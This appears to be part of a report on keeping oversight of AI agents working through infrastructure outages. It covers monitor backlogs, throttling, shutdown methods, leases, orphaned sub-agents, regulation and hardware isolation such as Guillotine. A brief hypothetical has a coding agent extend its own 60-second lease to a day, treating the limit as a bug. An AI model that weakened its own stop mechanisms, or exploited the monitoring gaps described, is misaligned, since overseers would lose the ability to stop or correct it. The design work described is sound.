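Carlucci and colleagues point out that even a working monitor of this kind may deliver its score after a reviewer has merged the agent's code. They cite OpenAI's description of its internal monitoring, in which human review comes about 30 minutes after an exchange ends.

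An outage lengthens that delay by more than its own duration. Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 transcripts a minute and the monitor can read 1,200. If the monitor is down for an hour, 60,000 transcripts are waiting when it restarts. New ones keep coming, so the monitor can clear only 200 of the backlog a minute, which takes five hours. Monitoring returns to normal six hours after the outage began.

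The time a monitor needs to clear its backlog after an outage is the length of the outage divided by the monitor's spare capacity, expressed as a share of normal traffic. After a one-hour outage, a monitor with 5 percent spare capacity needs 20 hours to catch up, one with 20 percent needs five hours, and one with 30 percent needs three hours and 20 minutes. A margin of 20 percent is realistic. Google Cloud's *Overview* of Model Armor's integrations recommends a quota 20 to 30 percent above the expected peak. Model Armor screens messages as they pass, so it has no backlog of this kind, but a team that gave the same margin to a monitor that checks actions afterward would face these recovery times.

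The order in which the monitor reads transcripts also matters. If it reads the oldest first, a transcript that arrives just after the restart waits 50 minutes, and the delay shrinks slowly over the next five hours. An agent that goes wrong during that time can keep acting until the monitor reads its transcript. If the monitor reads the newest first, it checks current work promptly, but the transcripts from the start of the outage stay unread for six hours.

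It would be better to read the riskiest transcripts in the backlog first. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of its real-time classifiers from 23 percent to about 1 percent by running a light check on all traffic and using heavier analysis only on what that check flags. A similar check could sort the backlog, moving transcripts that include deletions or payments to the front. It could also stand in for the main monitor during an outage, if it runs on separate infrastructure.

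### Slowing the agents down

With the same figures as before, the backlog also shrinks much faster if the agents produce less. One of Carlucci and colleagues' safety constraints applies when an AI system acts faster than the oversight pipeline can detect and intervene. The company must then notice the gap and either slow the system or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up.

| Agents during the one-hour outage | Agents after the restart | Backlog at restart | Time to clear it |
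|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Full speed | 60,000 | 5 hours |
| Full speed | Half speed | 60,000 | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| Full speed | Paused | 60,000 | 50 minutes |
| Half speed | Full speed | 30,000 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Half speed | Half speed | 30,000 | 43 minutes |
| Paused | Full speed | 0 | None |

Running the agents at half speed after the restart loses about 43 minutes of their normal output, and pausing them completely loses 50. The difference is small, and the pause restores normal oversight more than half an hour sooner. Half speed makes more sense when people are waiting for the agents' results.

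The company could automate this by tying the agents' speed to the age of the oldest unread transcript. For instance, agents might run normally while that age is below five minutes, drop to half speed at fifteen minutes, and pause at an hour. If the program controlling their speed can't determine that age, it should slow the agents down rather than assume the age is low.

Carlucci and colleagues didn't test this constraint or propose any speeds. The main weakness of slowing an agent is that it limits how many unread actions accumulate but doesn't make any one of them safer. The agent in the running example can delete forty jobs with one command, however slowly it runs. Slowing down works best against damage that builds up, such as hundreds of small code changes that each repeat the same mistake. The company still needs a check that can block irreversible actions.

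### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A self-driving car that needs help from a remote human faces the same choice as an agent that needs approval. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had to make decisions for hundreds of trips at once.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. During a power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed the answers. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion on already crowded streets.

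Pictures from that evening show cars standing in intersections with their hazard lights flashing. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a report based on the mayor's text messages, says the mayor wrote to Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 pm, and at 8:24 pm the chief executive told the mayor that all the reported locations were clear. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report, says the service resumed a day later.

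A less direct source gives larger figures. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day, and that people had to remove about 60 cars by hand. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Waymo's remote staff hadn't lost power. According to GSMinfo, some of them work in the Philippines. They were reachable in principle, but the blackout made the cars all need help at the same time. A team with spare capacity on a normal day can fall far behind when that happens. As an invented example, suppose a fleet normally sends 10 questions a minute and the staff can answer 15. If a blackout raises the rate to 100 a minute, 850 questions are waiting after ten minutes, and the staff would need almost an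 hour to answer them even if no more arrived.

The same could happen to a company whose agents all ask for human approval when their monitor goes down. Each request is sensible on its own, but the engineers who would have to answer are busy repairing the monitor. A company can estimate the load in advance by multiplying the number of agents by the approvals each would need per hour, then comparing the result with the number of requests its reviewers can read in an hour.

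Cyprus Mail quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More staff would help, but a company would have to pay for people it rarely needs. Waymo's changes reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote staff. Smart Cities Dive reports that during the blackout the company directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. Afterwards it began a fleet-wide update that gives the cars more information about regional power outages. One instruction to the whole fleet replaces a separate answer to every car. Engineers could likewise put all their coding agents into a reduced mode with one decision, and individually approve only the few actions that can't wait.

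The comparison with AI agents is limited because a stopped car can block the road, while a stopped coding agent usually just delays somebody's work. But the blackout shows why a company has to choose the safe state carefully, since a car that stops in an intersection instead of parking can block a fire engine.

### Coming back after an outage

On 12 and 13 November 2026, an outage of about 24 hours disrupted Microsoft 365, a suite of email and office services. Microsoft attributed it to a latent software problem that surfaced amid changes in network traffic and reduced gateway capacity. Although no AI agent caused the outage, *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, uses it to discuss what AI agents should be allowed to do when a service returns.

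The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payments and some applications closed over the weekend while Microsoft restored its services. Staff reopened them one at a time after checks, and all were running by Monday afternoon. The council had good reason to be cautious, because Microsoft could tell customers that email worked again but not which of their payments or applications had gone through.

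An agent that loses its connection in the middle of a task has the same problem. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical hospital purchasing agent that orders medical supplies just before the connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent's saved record still lists the order as unconfirmed. If the agent tries again, the hospital gets two shipments. But if the supplier had never received the order, forbidding the agent from acting at all would leave the hospital with no shipment.

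Engineers reduce this danger with idempotent requests, which have the same effect however many times a program sends them. The agent attaches a unique number to the order, and the supplier's system records it. If a second request arrives with the same number, the system returns the original confirmation and creates no new order. This protection can fail if the supplier deletes old numbers after a day and the outage lasts longer, or if the agent restarts without its memory and generates a new number for the same order. An employee who phones in the order during the outage may not use a number at all, so somebody has to compare the agent's records with the supplier's before the agent continues.

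In the running example, whether the agent can safely repeat its command depends on how it phrased the command. If the command was to delete forty jobs by their unique identifiers, repeating it is harmless because those jobs are already gone. If the command was to delete every job that isn't responding, repeating it could delete a different set, and jobs are especially likely to be unresponsive just after an outage.

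Approvals can also go out of date. An engineer who approved the deletion before the outage judged the situation as it was then. Eurasia Review argues that a stored approval shouldn't last forever, and that the system should check authorisation again before it repeats an action. A short expiry time on each approval would achieve this, but busy people would have to answer the same question twice.

The company also has to deal with what the agents did while unmonitored. Carlucci and colleagues propose that if an AI system outran its oversight and losses occurred, the company should halt it and, before it resumes, audit everything it did in that period, repair the harm, and change the architecture to prevent a repeat. The condition about losses is weak because the company may not know whether there were any until it has done the audit. It would be safer to withhold the riskier permissions until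 the monitor has read all the transcripts from the outage. In the backlog example, reading them takes 50 minutes if the agents stay paused, a delay most companies could tolerate.

The audit should start with work that other systems may already have used. Carlucci and colleagues describe harmful output that automated pipelines use before anyone can intervene. They want the company to trace every deployed service and merged change that depends on unverified work, and to revoke any credentials the agent derived from excess permissions. If the log store failed too, there may be no transcripts, and the company will have to reconstruct events from the cluster's own records or a supplier's order list. Work that nobody can reconstruct may have to be done again.

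Permissions can then return in stages, much as Hamilton reopened its services. The coding agent might be allowed to merge code again once the monitor has caught up, and to delete jobs again once someone has checked the list of running jobs against the teams' own records. Agents should also resume at slightly different times, because thousands of simultaneous retries could overload the newly recovered service.

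Eurasia Review suggests that customers run two tests before they buy an agent. In the first, the vendor simulates an order that the supplier accepts without sending a confirmation, an employee checks the order through another channel, and the vendor then restores the agent's connection. The agent passes if the next shift can find out what happened and the supplier has exactly one authorised order. In the second, the customer tries to stop the agent from spending money while it continues to read records and prepare drafts.

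## Will a shutdown command still work when the infrastructure is damaged?

Blocking or queueing an agent's requests works only while the software around the agent is still checking them. If that software has failed, or the agent has already done harm, the company has to shut the agent down. But the outage that made the shutdown necessary may also have broken the usual way of shutting the agent down.

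### Five ways to stop one agent

In the running example, an engineer can end the agent's process, tell the cluster manager to remove the agent, revoke its credentials, disconnect its machine from the network, or cut the power. The table describes a typical cluster, so the details will vary.

| Method | What it needs | What it leaves running | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the process | Access to the agent's machine | Jobs the agent started on other machines | Leaves an operation half finished |
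| Instruct the cluster manager | A working control plane, a login, and contact with the agent's machine | Jobs the agent submitted separately, and its requests to outside services | Deletes the agent's temporary files; a wrong selection stops other teams' jobs |
| Revoke credentials | The login system, and services that check for revoked credentials | The process, and anything it can do without logging in | Locks out every other program that uses the same credentials |
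| Isolate the network | Access to a switch or firewall | The process, and commands that other systems have already accepted | Cuts off the monitor and the engineers too |
| Cut the power | Someone at the switch, or separate hardware that controls the power remotely | Everything on other machines | Corrupts data and logs, and stops all other work on the machine |

Ending the agent's process is the least disruptive method, but the cluster manager may undo it. Cluster managers restart programs that stop unexpectedly, so that a crashed web server, for example, recovers without human help. If an engineer logs in to the machine and kills the agent there, Kubernetes will often restart it within seconds. To keep it off, the engineer has to change the instructions stored in the control plane, which OpenAI's engineers couldn't use in December 2024.

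Disconnecting the agent's machine from the network can have a similar result. When a machine has been out of contact for about five minutes, Kubernetes by default treats it as failed and starts replacements for its long-running programs on other machines. The engineer could end up with two agents, the original still running without network access and a new one with full access.

Revoking a credential may not stop an agent immediately, because many services accept a signed digital token without checking with the login system that it is still valid. The agent can keep using such a token until it expires. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, argue that withdrawing a permission in the middle of a long task must interrupt the agents, so a check at the start isn't enough.

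Cutting the power is the method most likely to work in an outage, but the engineer has to cut it at the machine. Turning off the mains supply to a data centre may leave the machine running for hours, because batteries and generators take over.

Stopping the agent doesn't restore the forty deleted jobs. Carlucci and colleagues require a company to restore a lost shutdown capability before the agent continues. If harm has already followed, they also require the company to stop or isolate the agent some other way, such as by terminating it at the infrastructure level, isolating the network or revoking credentials. The company must then remove the dependency that blocked the shutdown before it deploys the agent again. The researchers don't explain how the company would notice that it had lost the shutdown capability. One way would be to regularly stop a dummy agent by each method, which would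 also have exposed the unwanted restart.

### When several companies hold the switches

The running example keeps nearly everything inside one company, but many agents depend on several companies. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Typically, the model's developer controls the model and its servers, the customer controls the tool connections, and a cloud company or utility controls much of the rest.

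Each of them can stop only part of the activity. If the developer stops the model from answering, the agent's program keeps running and any tool calls it has already sent still go through. If the customer shuts down the program's server, somebody can start the program on another server. Perez adds that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face revealed a seventh place to intervene, the channel that the agents used to communicate.

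A company may also be unable to stop one use of a model without stopping all of them. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't finish restoring access until 1 July. Businesses that relied on those models lost access even if the order didn't concern them.

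Voluntary cooperation between the firms involved can be fragile. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers had to contain it together, and one participant later said that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez wants the law to make each party maintain its own means of stopping an agent, and to require a joint plan before deployment.

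When more parties can issue a stop command, impostors have more chances to send a false one. Perez therefore wants the command authenticated by a mechanism that the agent can't influence. If that mechanism uses the ordinary login system, it creates a new shared dependency. One way to avoid this is to give each machine a copy of a verification key in advance and lock the matching signing key in a safe. Each machine can then check a signed stop command without contacting anything else, though someone still has to deliver the command to it.

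### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

An agent can start other agents to share out a task. Suppose the coding agent starts five sub-agents on other machines, and each investigates eight of the forty jobs. If an engineer ends the parent agent, the sub-agents may carry on with valid credentials, although nobody is waiting for their results. Reid and colleagues call them orphaned instances, and trace the problem to gaps in how an organisation keeps track of its agents. They propose these controls:

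- **Recursive shutdown:** when the parent agent shuts down, it signals its sub-agents to shut down too.
- **Limited lifespan:** each sub-agent stops automatically after a set time.
- **Caps:** the platform limits how many sub-agents can run at once, how often they can call other services, and how much computing power they can use.

Recursive shutdown works when the parent stops in an orderly way. The parent can't send the signal if its machine loses power, and the signal won't arrive if the network has failed. The time limit still works in both cases, as long as a program outside the sub-agent enforces it.

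But a time limit on each sub-agent doesn't necessarily limit how long the work can continue. If every sub-agent may live for an hour and may start others that also get an hour, the work can continue indefinitely. A sub-agent should therefore get no more time than its parent has left. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend that permissions become narrower each time one agent delegates to another.

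Caps reduce the damage that orphaned sub-agents can do in the meantime. For example, if at most 20 sub-agents can run at once, each can send 30 requests a minute, and all expire within ten minutes, then the orphans can send at most 6,000 requests. Such caps are useful against many small mistakes but protect poorly when one request can delete a database.

Reid and colleagues also recommend giving every running agent its own identity, linked to a person responsible for it. An engineer could then look up all the descendants of the agent that went wrong. The company should keep a register of these identities somewhere that will survive the loss of the cluster, or the engineer won't know which agents are missing.

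### Stopping when a signal ceases

Most of these methods work only if a command reaches its target. Safety engineers often prefer the opposite, a machine that runs only while it receives a signal. In a factory's emergency stop circuit, a current flows through a loop of wire. Pressing the button, cutting the cable or losing power stops the current, and the machine stops. In trains, air pressure in a pipe along the train commonly holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods drop in when the power fails.

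A safety mechanism can fail when the equipment it depends on is shut down. In July 2013, an oil train parked above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic relied heavily on locomotive brakes that needed air pressure to hold. After a fire on the locomotive, firefighters shut down the engine, which was a reasonable precaution, but the engine also supplied air to the brakes. The pressure slowly leaked away, and the handbrakes weren't enough to hold the train. It rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

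A stop command needs working infrastructure at the moment of use. A machine can instead be designed to stop when it loses a signal, but then every broken cable halts it, even when nothing dangerous is happening, and people tired of the false stops may disable the mechanism.

### Leases

Software engineers can apply the same principle by giving an AI agent a lease, which is permission to run for a limited time. A small service grants and renews the lease. If the lease expires before a renewal arrives, a program on the agent's machine, outside the agent's sandbox, ends the agent's process. Nobody has to send a stop command, so the agent stops even if the control plane, the login system and the network have all failed.

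Suppose the lease lasts 60 seconds, the machine's clock may be wrong by one second, and the agent's longest uninterruptible action takes ten seconds. In the worst case, the agent begins that action just before the lease expires. It therefore stops within

60 + 1 + 10 = 71 seconds

of its last grant. If the renewal service stops renewing because the monitor has gone silent, the time it takes to notice comes on top. With the 30-second heartbeat timeout from the earlier example, the service might grant one last lease just before the timeout, and the agent could run for up to 101 seconds after the monitor crashed. This is enough time to delete forty jobs many times over, so a lease can't replace the permission check. It limits how long an agent can run without oversight.

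Leases can also stop agents by mistake. Suppose the machine first asks for a renewal 30 seconds after the last grant and, if that fails, tries again at 40 and 50 seconds. If each attempt fails one percent of the time, independently of the others, all three fail once in a million lease periods (0.01³). An agent that renews every 30 seconds goes through about a million leases a year, so it would have about one false stop a year. A company with 1,000 agents would have nearly three a day.

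In a shared outage, the attempts no longer fail independently. If the renewal service goes down for less than 20 seconds, every agent still has an attempt left when the service returns. An outage of 35 seconds stops about half of the agents, and one of more than 50 seconds stops them all. A monthly outage that long would stop each agent twelve times a year, compared with about once a year from unrelated failures.

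Changing the length of the lease eases one problem but worsens the other. In the table, the clock error and the longest action stay constant, and the time between renewal attempts is proportional to the length of the lease.

| Lease | Agent stops within | Outage that stops no agents | Outage that stops all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 21 seconds | Under 3 seconds | Over 8 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 71 seconds | Under 20 seconds | Over 50 seconds |
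| 10 minutes | 10 minutes 11 seconds | Under 3 minutes 20 seconds | Over 8 minutes 20 seconds |

The company could instead run three renewal services and let an agent continue as long as any two of them approve. If each service is down 0.1 percent of the time and they fail independently, two or more are down at once only about 0.0003 percent of the time. This also prevents a single faulty service that approves every renewal from keeping an agent running by itself. As with monitors, most of this benefit disappears if the three services share a login system or a power supply.

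The agent must not be able to renew or ignore its own lease, which it could do even without bad intent. Suppose someone asks the coding agent why its sessions keep ending after a minute. It finds a 60-second limit in a configuration file, concludes that the limit is a bug, and changes it to a day. The countdown program, its settings, the clock and the renewal key must therefore be out of the agent's reach. Making the agent's credentials expire with the lease is safer still, because outside services will then refuse its requests even if the countdown program has crashed.

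The conditions for renewing a lease matter just as much. A service that renews every lease automatically provides no protection when the monitor fails. The service could instead require a recent heartbeat from the monitor and a recent successful test of the stop command. This would also implement the shutdown requirement from Carlucci and colleagues, since an agent that nobody can stop would lose its permission within about a minute.

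Perez describes proposals to build leases into AI processors, which would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. He points out that leases reverse the usual default, in which a system runs until someone orders it to stop, but that their value depends on who decides whether to renew them and on what evidence. An expired lease would also stop every program on the processors, including any monitor that shares them with the agent.

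### When stopping is dangerous

Some systems need working infrastructure to stay safe even after they shut down. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the operating reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shut down automatically, as designed. But their fuel kept producing heat. The tsunami then knocked out most of the generators that powered the cooling, and three reactors melted down.

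Few AI agents control anything comparable, but some do work that can't end abruptly without harm. An agent that trades shares may hold positions that lose money while nobody manages them. An agent that orders medicine for a hospital may be the only one tracking what is running out.

The machine safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control before cutting the power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on afterwards. An expired lease could work like a category 1 stop by starting a short, conventional program that finishes or undoes the agent's current operation and then ends the process. Engineers would have to write and test that program for each kind of operation, and it shouldn't need the language model, which may be unreachable.

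Essential services also need a way to continue without the AI. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI-related interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep the water running. According to Perez, American continuity rules for health care, electricity and banking require emergency and recovery plans, but none requires providers to be able to deliver the service without AI. Where an agent controls physical equipment, he also wants a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a login.

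Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a share of decisions for people so that they stay able to do the work by hand. This costs money every day for an event that may never come, but a pharmacy's staff can't learn to forecast demand by hand during an outage.

Perez also suggests delaying the final effect of certain actions, for example by holding a payment before settlement or keeping deleted data recoverable for a time, as Railway now does. The delay protects customers even if every attempt to stop the agent fails, but it doesn't suit urgent actions.

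Stopping an AI is most dangerous when it means disabling infrastructure that everyone shares. In 2025, the American research organisation RAND studied global options against a rogue AI, including a worldwide internet shutdown and electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, which can damage electronics over a wide area. Either measure could also disable the networks that responders would need to find the affected machines, coordinate across borders and check whether the AI had stopped. Hospitals, payment systems and power companies would need the same networks. An AI on a machine with its own power supply could keep running offline, so the measure might harm the responders more than the AI.

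A single company faces the same problem on a smaller scale when it disconnects a data centre and finds that its chat service and staff directory ran there. Perez wants the authority that can order a shutdown to have its own continuity plan, so it can act without relying on the systems it may order shut down.

### Did nothing stop four out of five harmful systems?

Perez writes that nothing stopped the system in four of five documented harms, but he did not measure how often shutdown mechanisms fail.

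Perez began with 1,480 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, and set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements by applying rules he had set in advance and by judging some cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental. Of the remaining 1,213, he found no stop in 972, or 80 percent.

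Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. For instance, when a security robot ran into a small child in a California shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez coded the incident as having no stop because the harm was already over. Many other incidents involve deepfakes, defamation or misinformation, where there may be no running machine to switch off. The database also contains few of the cases where someone stopped a system in time, since these are less likely to make the news.

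The coding is also uncertain. The models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of the retained incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez also re-examined 24 incidents on which the models agreed, deliberately choosing harder cases, and changed the coding of five. The main result held up fairly well in his other checks. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 82.6 percent had no stop. Resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the overall share without a stop to about 86 percent.

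The 80 percent figure shows how rarely anyone interrupted a publicly reported harm. It can't show how often shutdown commands fail, and the results don't report incidents with damaged infrastructure separately.

The smaller categories are more useful for this question. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez judged that a stop was available but nobody used it. This can happen even when the stop is a simple button. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. Carlucci and colleagues list similar reasons an overseer might not shut down an AI system, such as assuming that someone else will handle it, or knowing what to do but facing personal consequences for doing it.

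In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing, usually the legal authority to require one. That finding depends partly on a rule that classified harms from AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps. Among autonomous systems, however, the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases. Most of those 30 were vehicles and robots. Only six were software agents, which is too few to support conclusions about systems like the coding agent.

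### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Under Article 15, robustness may be achieved through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Redundancy is therefore optional, and the Act doesn't expressly require a stop button that works when the network is down.

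Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed these obligations until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It adds that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of one, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that cleans up a software company's test jobs would probably not be high-risk.

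Perez criticises the Act for not defining a safe state or saying how a system should reach one. When a high-risk system appears dangerous, the company using it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act sets the order in which these parties must be told and gives providers two to fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on its type, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

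Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments from several countries and found seven with binding requirements to stop a system. None of those in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would go further by requiring companies to preserve the model and its operating data when the government orders a stop, so that investigators could reconstruct what happened. Congress hasn't passed it, and it doesn't set the order in which a company should shut things down.

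## What are the ways to give oversight its own infrastructure?

During an outage, an alert or a stop command gets through only if some route avoids the broken equipment. A company can provide one by giving oversight its own programs, networks, machines, power or suppliers. More separation removes more shared dependencies, which lowers β in the beta-factor model, but it also costs more and creates new problems.

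### From a separate process to a separate region

The cheapest option is to run the monitor on the agent's machine as a separate process, meaning a program with its own memory. The monitor then keeps running if the agent's program crashes or freezes. It still depends on the same machine, network and power, and it can run short of memory when the agent's jobs use too much, unless engineers reserve a share for it.

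Oversight can run in a separate account with the same cloud provider, with its own logins, permissions and spending limits. PocketOS lost access to both its data and its backups through one token, but a token for one account normally can't delete anything in another. Both accounts still use the provider's login service, network and machines. The extra cost is small, but someone has to administer both accounts, and an engineer with full rights in both can make the same mistake in each.

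A separate cluster also has its own control plane, so an overload on the agents' cluster doesn't stop engineers from managing the monitor. Separation doesn't help if both clusters receive the same bad change. In December 2024, a faulty telemetry service reached all of OpenAI's clusters in about half an hour, so a separate cluster for the monitor would probably have received it too.

Amazon's *Static stability using Availability Zones* describes a defence against this. Amazon divides each cloud region into Availability Zones, which don't share power and are far enough apart that one storm or earthquake shouldn't hit them all. In EC2, its service for renting virtual machines, two zones in the same region get a software update on different days. If the update is faulty, engineers can withdraw it before it reaches the second zone.

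A monitor moved to another zone no longer shares a building or power supply with the system it monitors. Customers who rent a managed Kubernetes cluster from AWS get some of this protection automatically because AWS runs the cluster's control plane across several zones (*Understand resilience in Amazon EKS clusters*), but a wrong setting can still affect the whole cluster.

A separate region protects against faults that affect every zone in a region at once, such as the network congestion in Northern Virginia in 2021. But some cloud services have one control plane for the whole world. AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in US-EAST-1* explains that Northern Virginia hosts the control planes of many global AWS services. A company that moves its monitor to Ireland may still depend on Northern Virginia whenever it changes a permission. The company must also pay for sending every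 transcript across the Atlantic, and each check before an action takes roughly a tenth of a second longer.

### Capacity and rules that are ready before the outage

A monitor in a second zone helps only if enough machines are available there when the first zone fails. According to AWS guidance that Cloudaware republishes, launching machines during a failure is the cheaper approach, but it needs a working control plane and enough free machines in the other zones. Both may be missing in a large outage.

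Amazon's alternative is static stability, in which a system keeps doing what it was already doing when something it depends on fails. Engineers achieve this by reserving capacity in advance. AWS's *Zonal services* gives the example of a service that needs six machines and runs nine, three in each of three zones. If one zone fails, six machines remain and nobody has to start new ones. The company pays for 50 percent more machines than the service needs. Surviving the loss of one of *n* zones requires 1/(*n* − 1) more machines than the service needs, which is 100 percent more with two zones and 33 percent more with four.

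In the earlier backlog example, the agents produced 1,000 transcripts a minute. For a monitor spread over three zones to keep up after losing one, it must be able to read 500 a minute in each. With all three zones running, it can clear a one-hour backlog in two hours. After losing a zone, it has no spare capacity to reduce a backlog. To keep a 20 percent margin after such a loss, each zone has to handle 600 a minute, and the company pays for 80 percent more capacity than its normal traffic requires.

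Static stability also requires storing necessary information locally. Each physical server in EC2 stores everything it needs to route its customers' traffic. If the control plane fails, the server misses updates, but existing traffic still flows. A monitor can likewise store its rules, its settings, and the network addresses of the log store and alerting service, so that it keeps working when the configuration service or name lookup fails.

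The stored rules can become outdated. If an administrator removes a command from the allowlist during the outage, a permission check with an old copy will keep approving it. Engineers can timestamp each copy and make the check hold all irreversible actions once its copy is more than, say, an hour old.

Spreading every stage of oversight across zones can make a hidden fault affect more transcripts. Suppose each transcript passes through four services, for logging, monitoring, sorting and alerting, and each service runs in one of three zones picked at random. A bug in one zone silently drops messages, and the health checks don't detect it. By Amazon's arithmetic, a transcript has only a (2/3)⁴ chance, or about 20 percent, of avoiding the bad zone. If it stays in one zone throughout, the chance is 67 percent. Amazon builds some of its basic services to keep each request in one zone, and accepts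 the extra work of managing a separate copy of the service in each zone.

The same thinking applies to emergency controls. AWS's *Static stability* recommends removing control planes from the recovery path, because the most reliable recovery methods need the fewest changes. AWS sells an emergency switch for moving traffic between sites, and *Data and control planes for routing control* recommends operating it from the command line through its highly available data plane. An AI company could build a stop switch this way. A small service with copies in several zones would store a single value, "run" or "stop", and every agent's machine would read it every few seconds. Engineers could then stop the agents without needing the cluster to delete anything.

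### A management network and separate hardware

Out-of-band access usually means a second set of cables and switches that connects to the management ports of the servers and network equipment. Engineers reach it through another internet provider or a mobile connection. It is independent of the main network only if it also has its own logins and its own way of finding addresses, such as a printed list. In Facebook's 2021 outage, engineers lost their out-of-band access along with everything else. The second network costs money every month, and its cables may still enter the building through the same duct as the main ones.

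In most servers, the management port connects to a baseboard management controller, a small computer on the main circuit board with its own processor, memory and software. It runs on standby power whenever the server is plugged in. An engineer can use it to see the server's screen output, restart the machine or cut its power, even after the operating system has crashed.

The controller still shares the circuit board and the power feed with the server. Some companies also let it share the main network port to save a cable, which brings back the dependency the management network was meant to remove. Because the controller has almost complete power over the machine, the agent must not be able to reach it. Customers who rent virtual machines can't reach the controller, so they have to ask the provider's control plane to stop the machine.

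A data processing unit is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. Since the server's traffic passes through it, the card can block or count connections even if the server's own software has failed. AWS uses such cards to keep network and storage management off the processors that run customers' programs. A monitor on the card can detect that the agent contacted an outside service, but it can't read the message if it's encrypted. A company that monitors agents this way also has to buy a card for every server and keep another operating system up to date.

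A hypervisor is software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. It can supervise an agent from outside the agent's operating system, but an ordinary hypervisor uses the same processor and memory chips as the programs it supervises.

### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for models powerful enough to threaten humanity, by accident or through malice. A processor contains several cores, each of which can run a program. In Guillotine, some cores run only the model and others run only the supervising software. The supervising cores have memory that the model's cores can't reach. Private connections let the supervising cores pause the model's cores, read and change their memory, or switch them off.

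The model can send a request to the supervising software only by writing it in a small shared area of memory and sending a signal. The hardware limits the rate of these signals so that they can't overwhelm the supervising software. Every request to a network, a storage device or a graphics processor (GPU) is sent this way, so the software can record it and refuse it. Mickens and colleagues leave open how the software recognises bad behaviour.

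They add a physical layer and a legal one. The physical layer consists of an administrators' console, with its own connections to the supervising cores, and switches that can isolate the machines. There are six levels of isolation:

1. The model works normally under supervision.
2. The administrators restrict its inputs or outputs, or record more of them.
3. The model loses all contact with the outside, but its cores stay on so that the supervising cores can examine its memory.
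4. All cores lose power, and the cables are disconnected.
5. The cables are also damaged, so somebody has to replace them before a restart.
6. The equipment is destroyed, for example by fire or flooding.

The legal layer would force developers to run dangerous models on such machines and let inspectors check them.

Several rules make stopping easier than continuing. The supervising software can move the model to a stricter level but not to a looser one. Any three of the console's seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but loosening it takes five. Suppose each administrator has a 70 percent chance of being reachable during an outage, independently of the others. At least three would be reachable 97 percent of the time, and at least five 65 percent of the time. However, if the administrators share a login system, its failure could lock out all seven at once.

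The console and the supervising cores also exchange heartbeats, and a missing heartbeat moves the system to the fourth level, which cuts the power. Like an expired lease, this stops the model without a command, but it would also erase the memory that investigators would want to read. The third level would preserve that memory, but it relies on the supervising cores, which may have failed.

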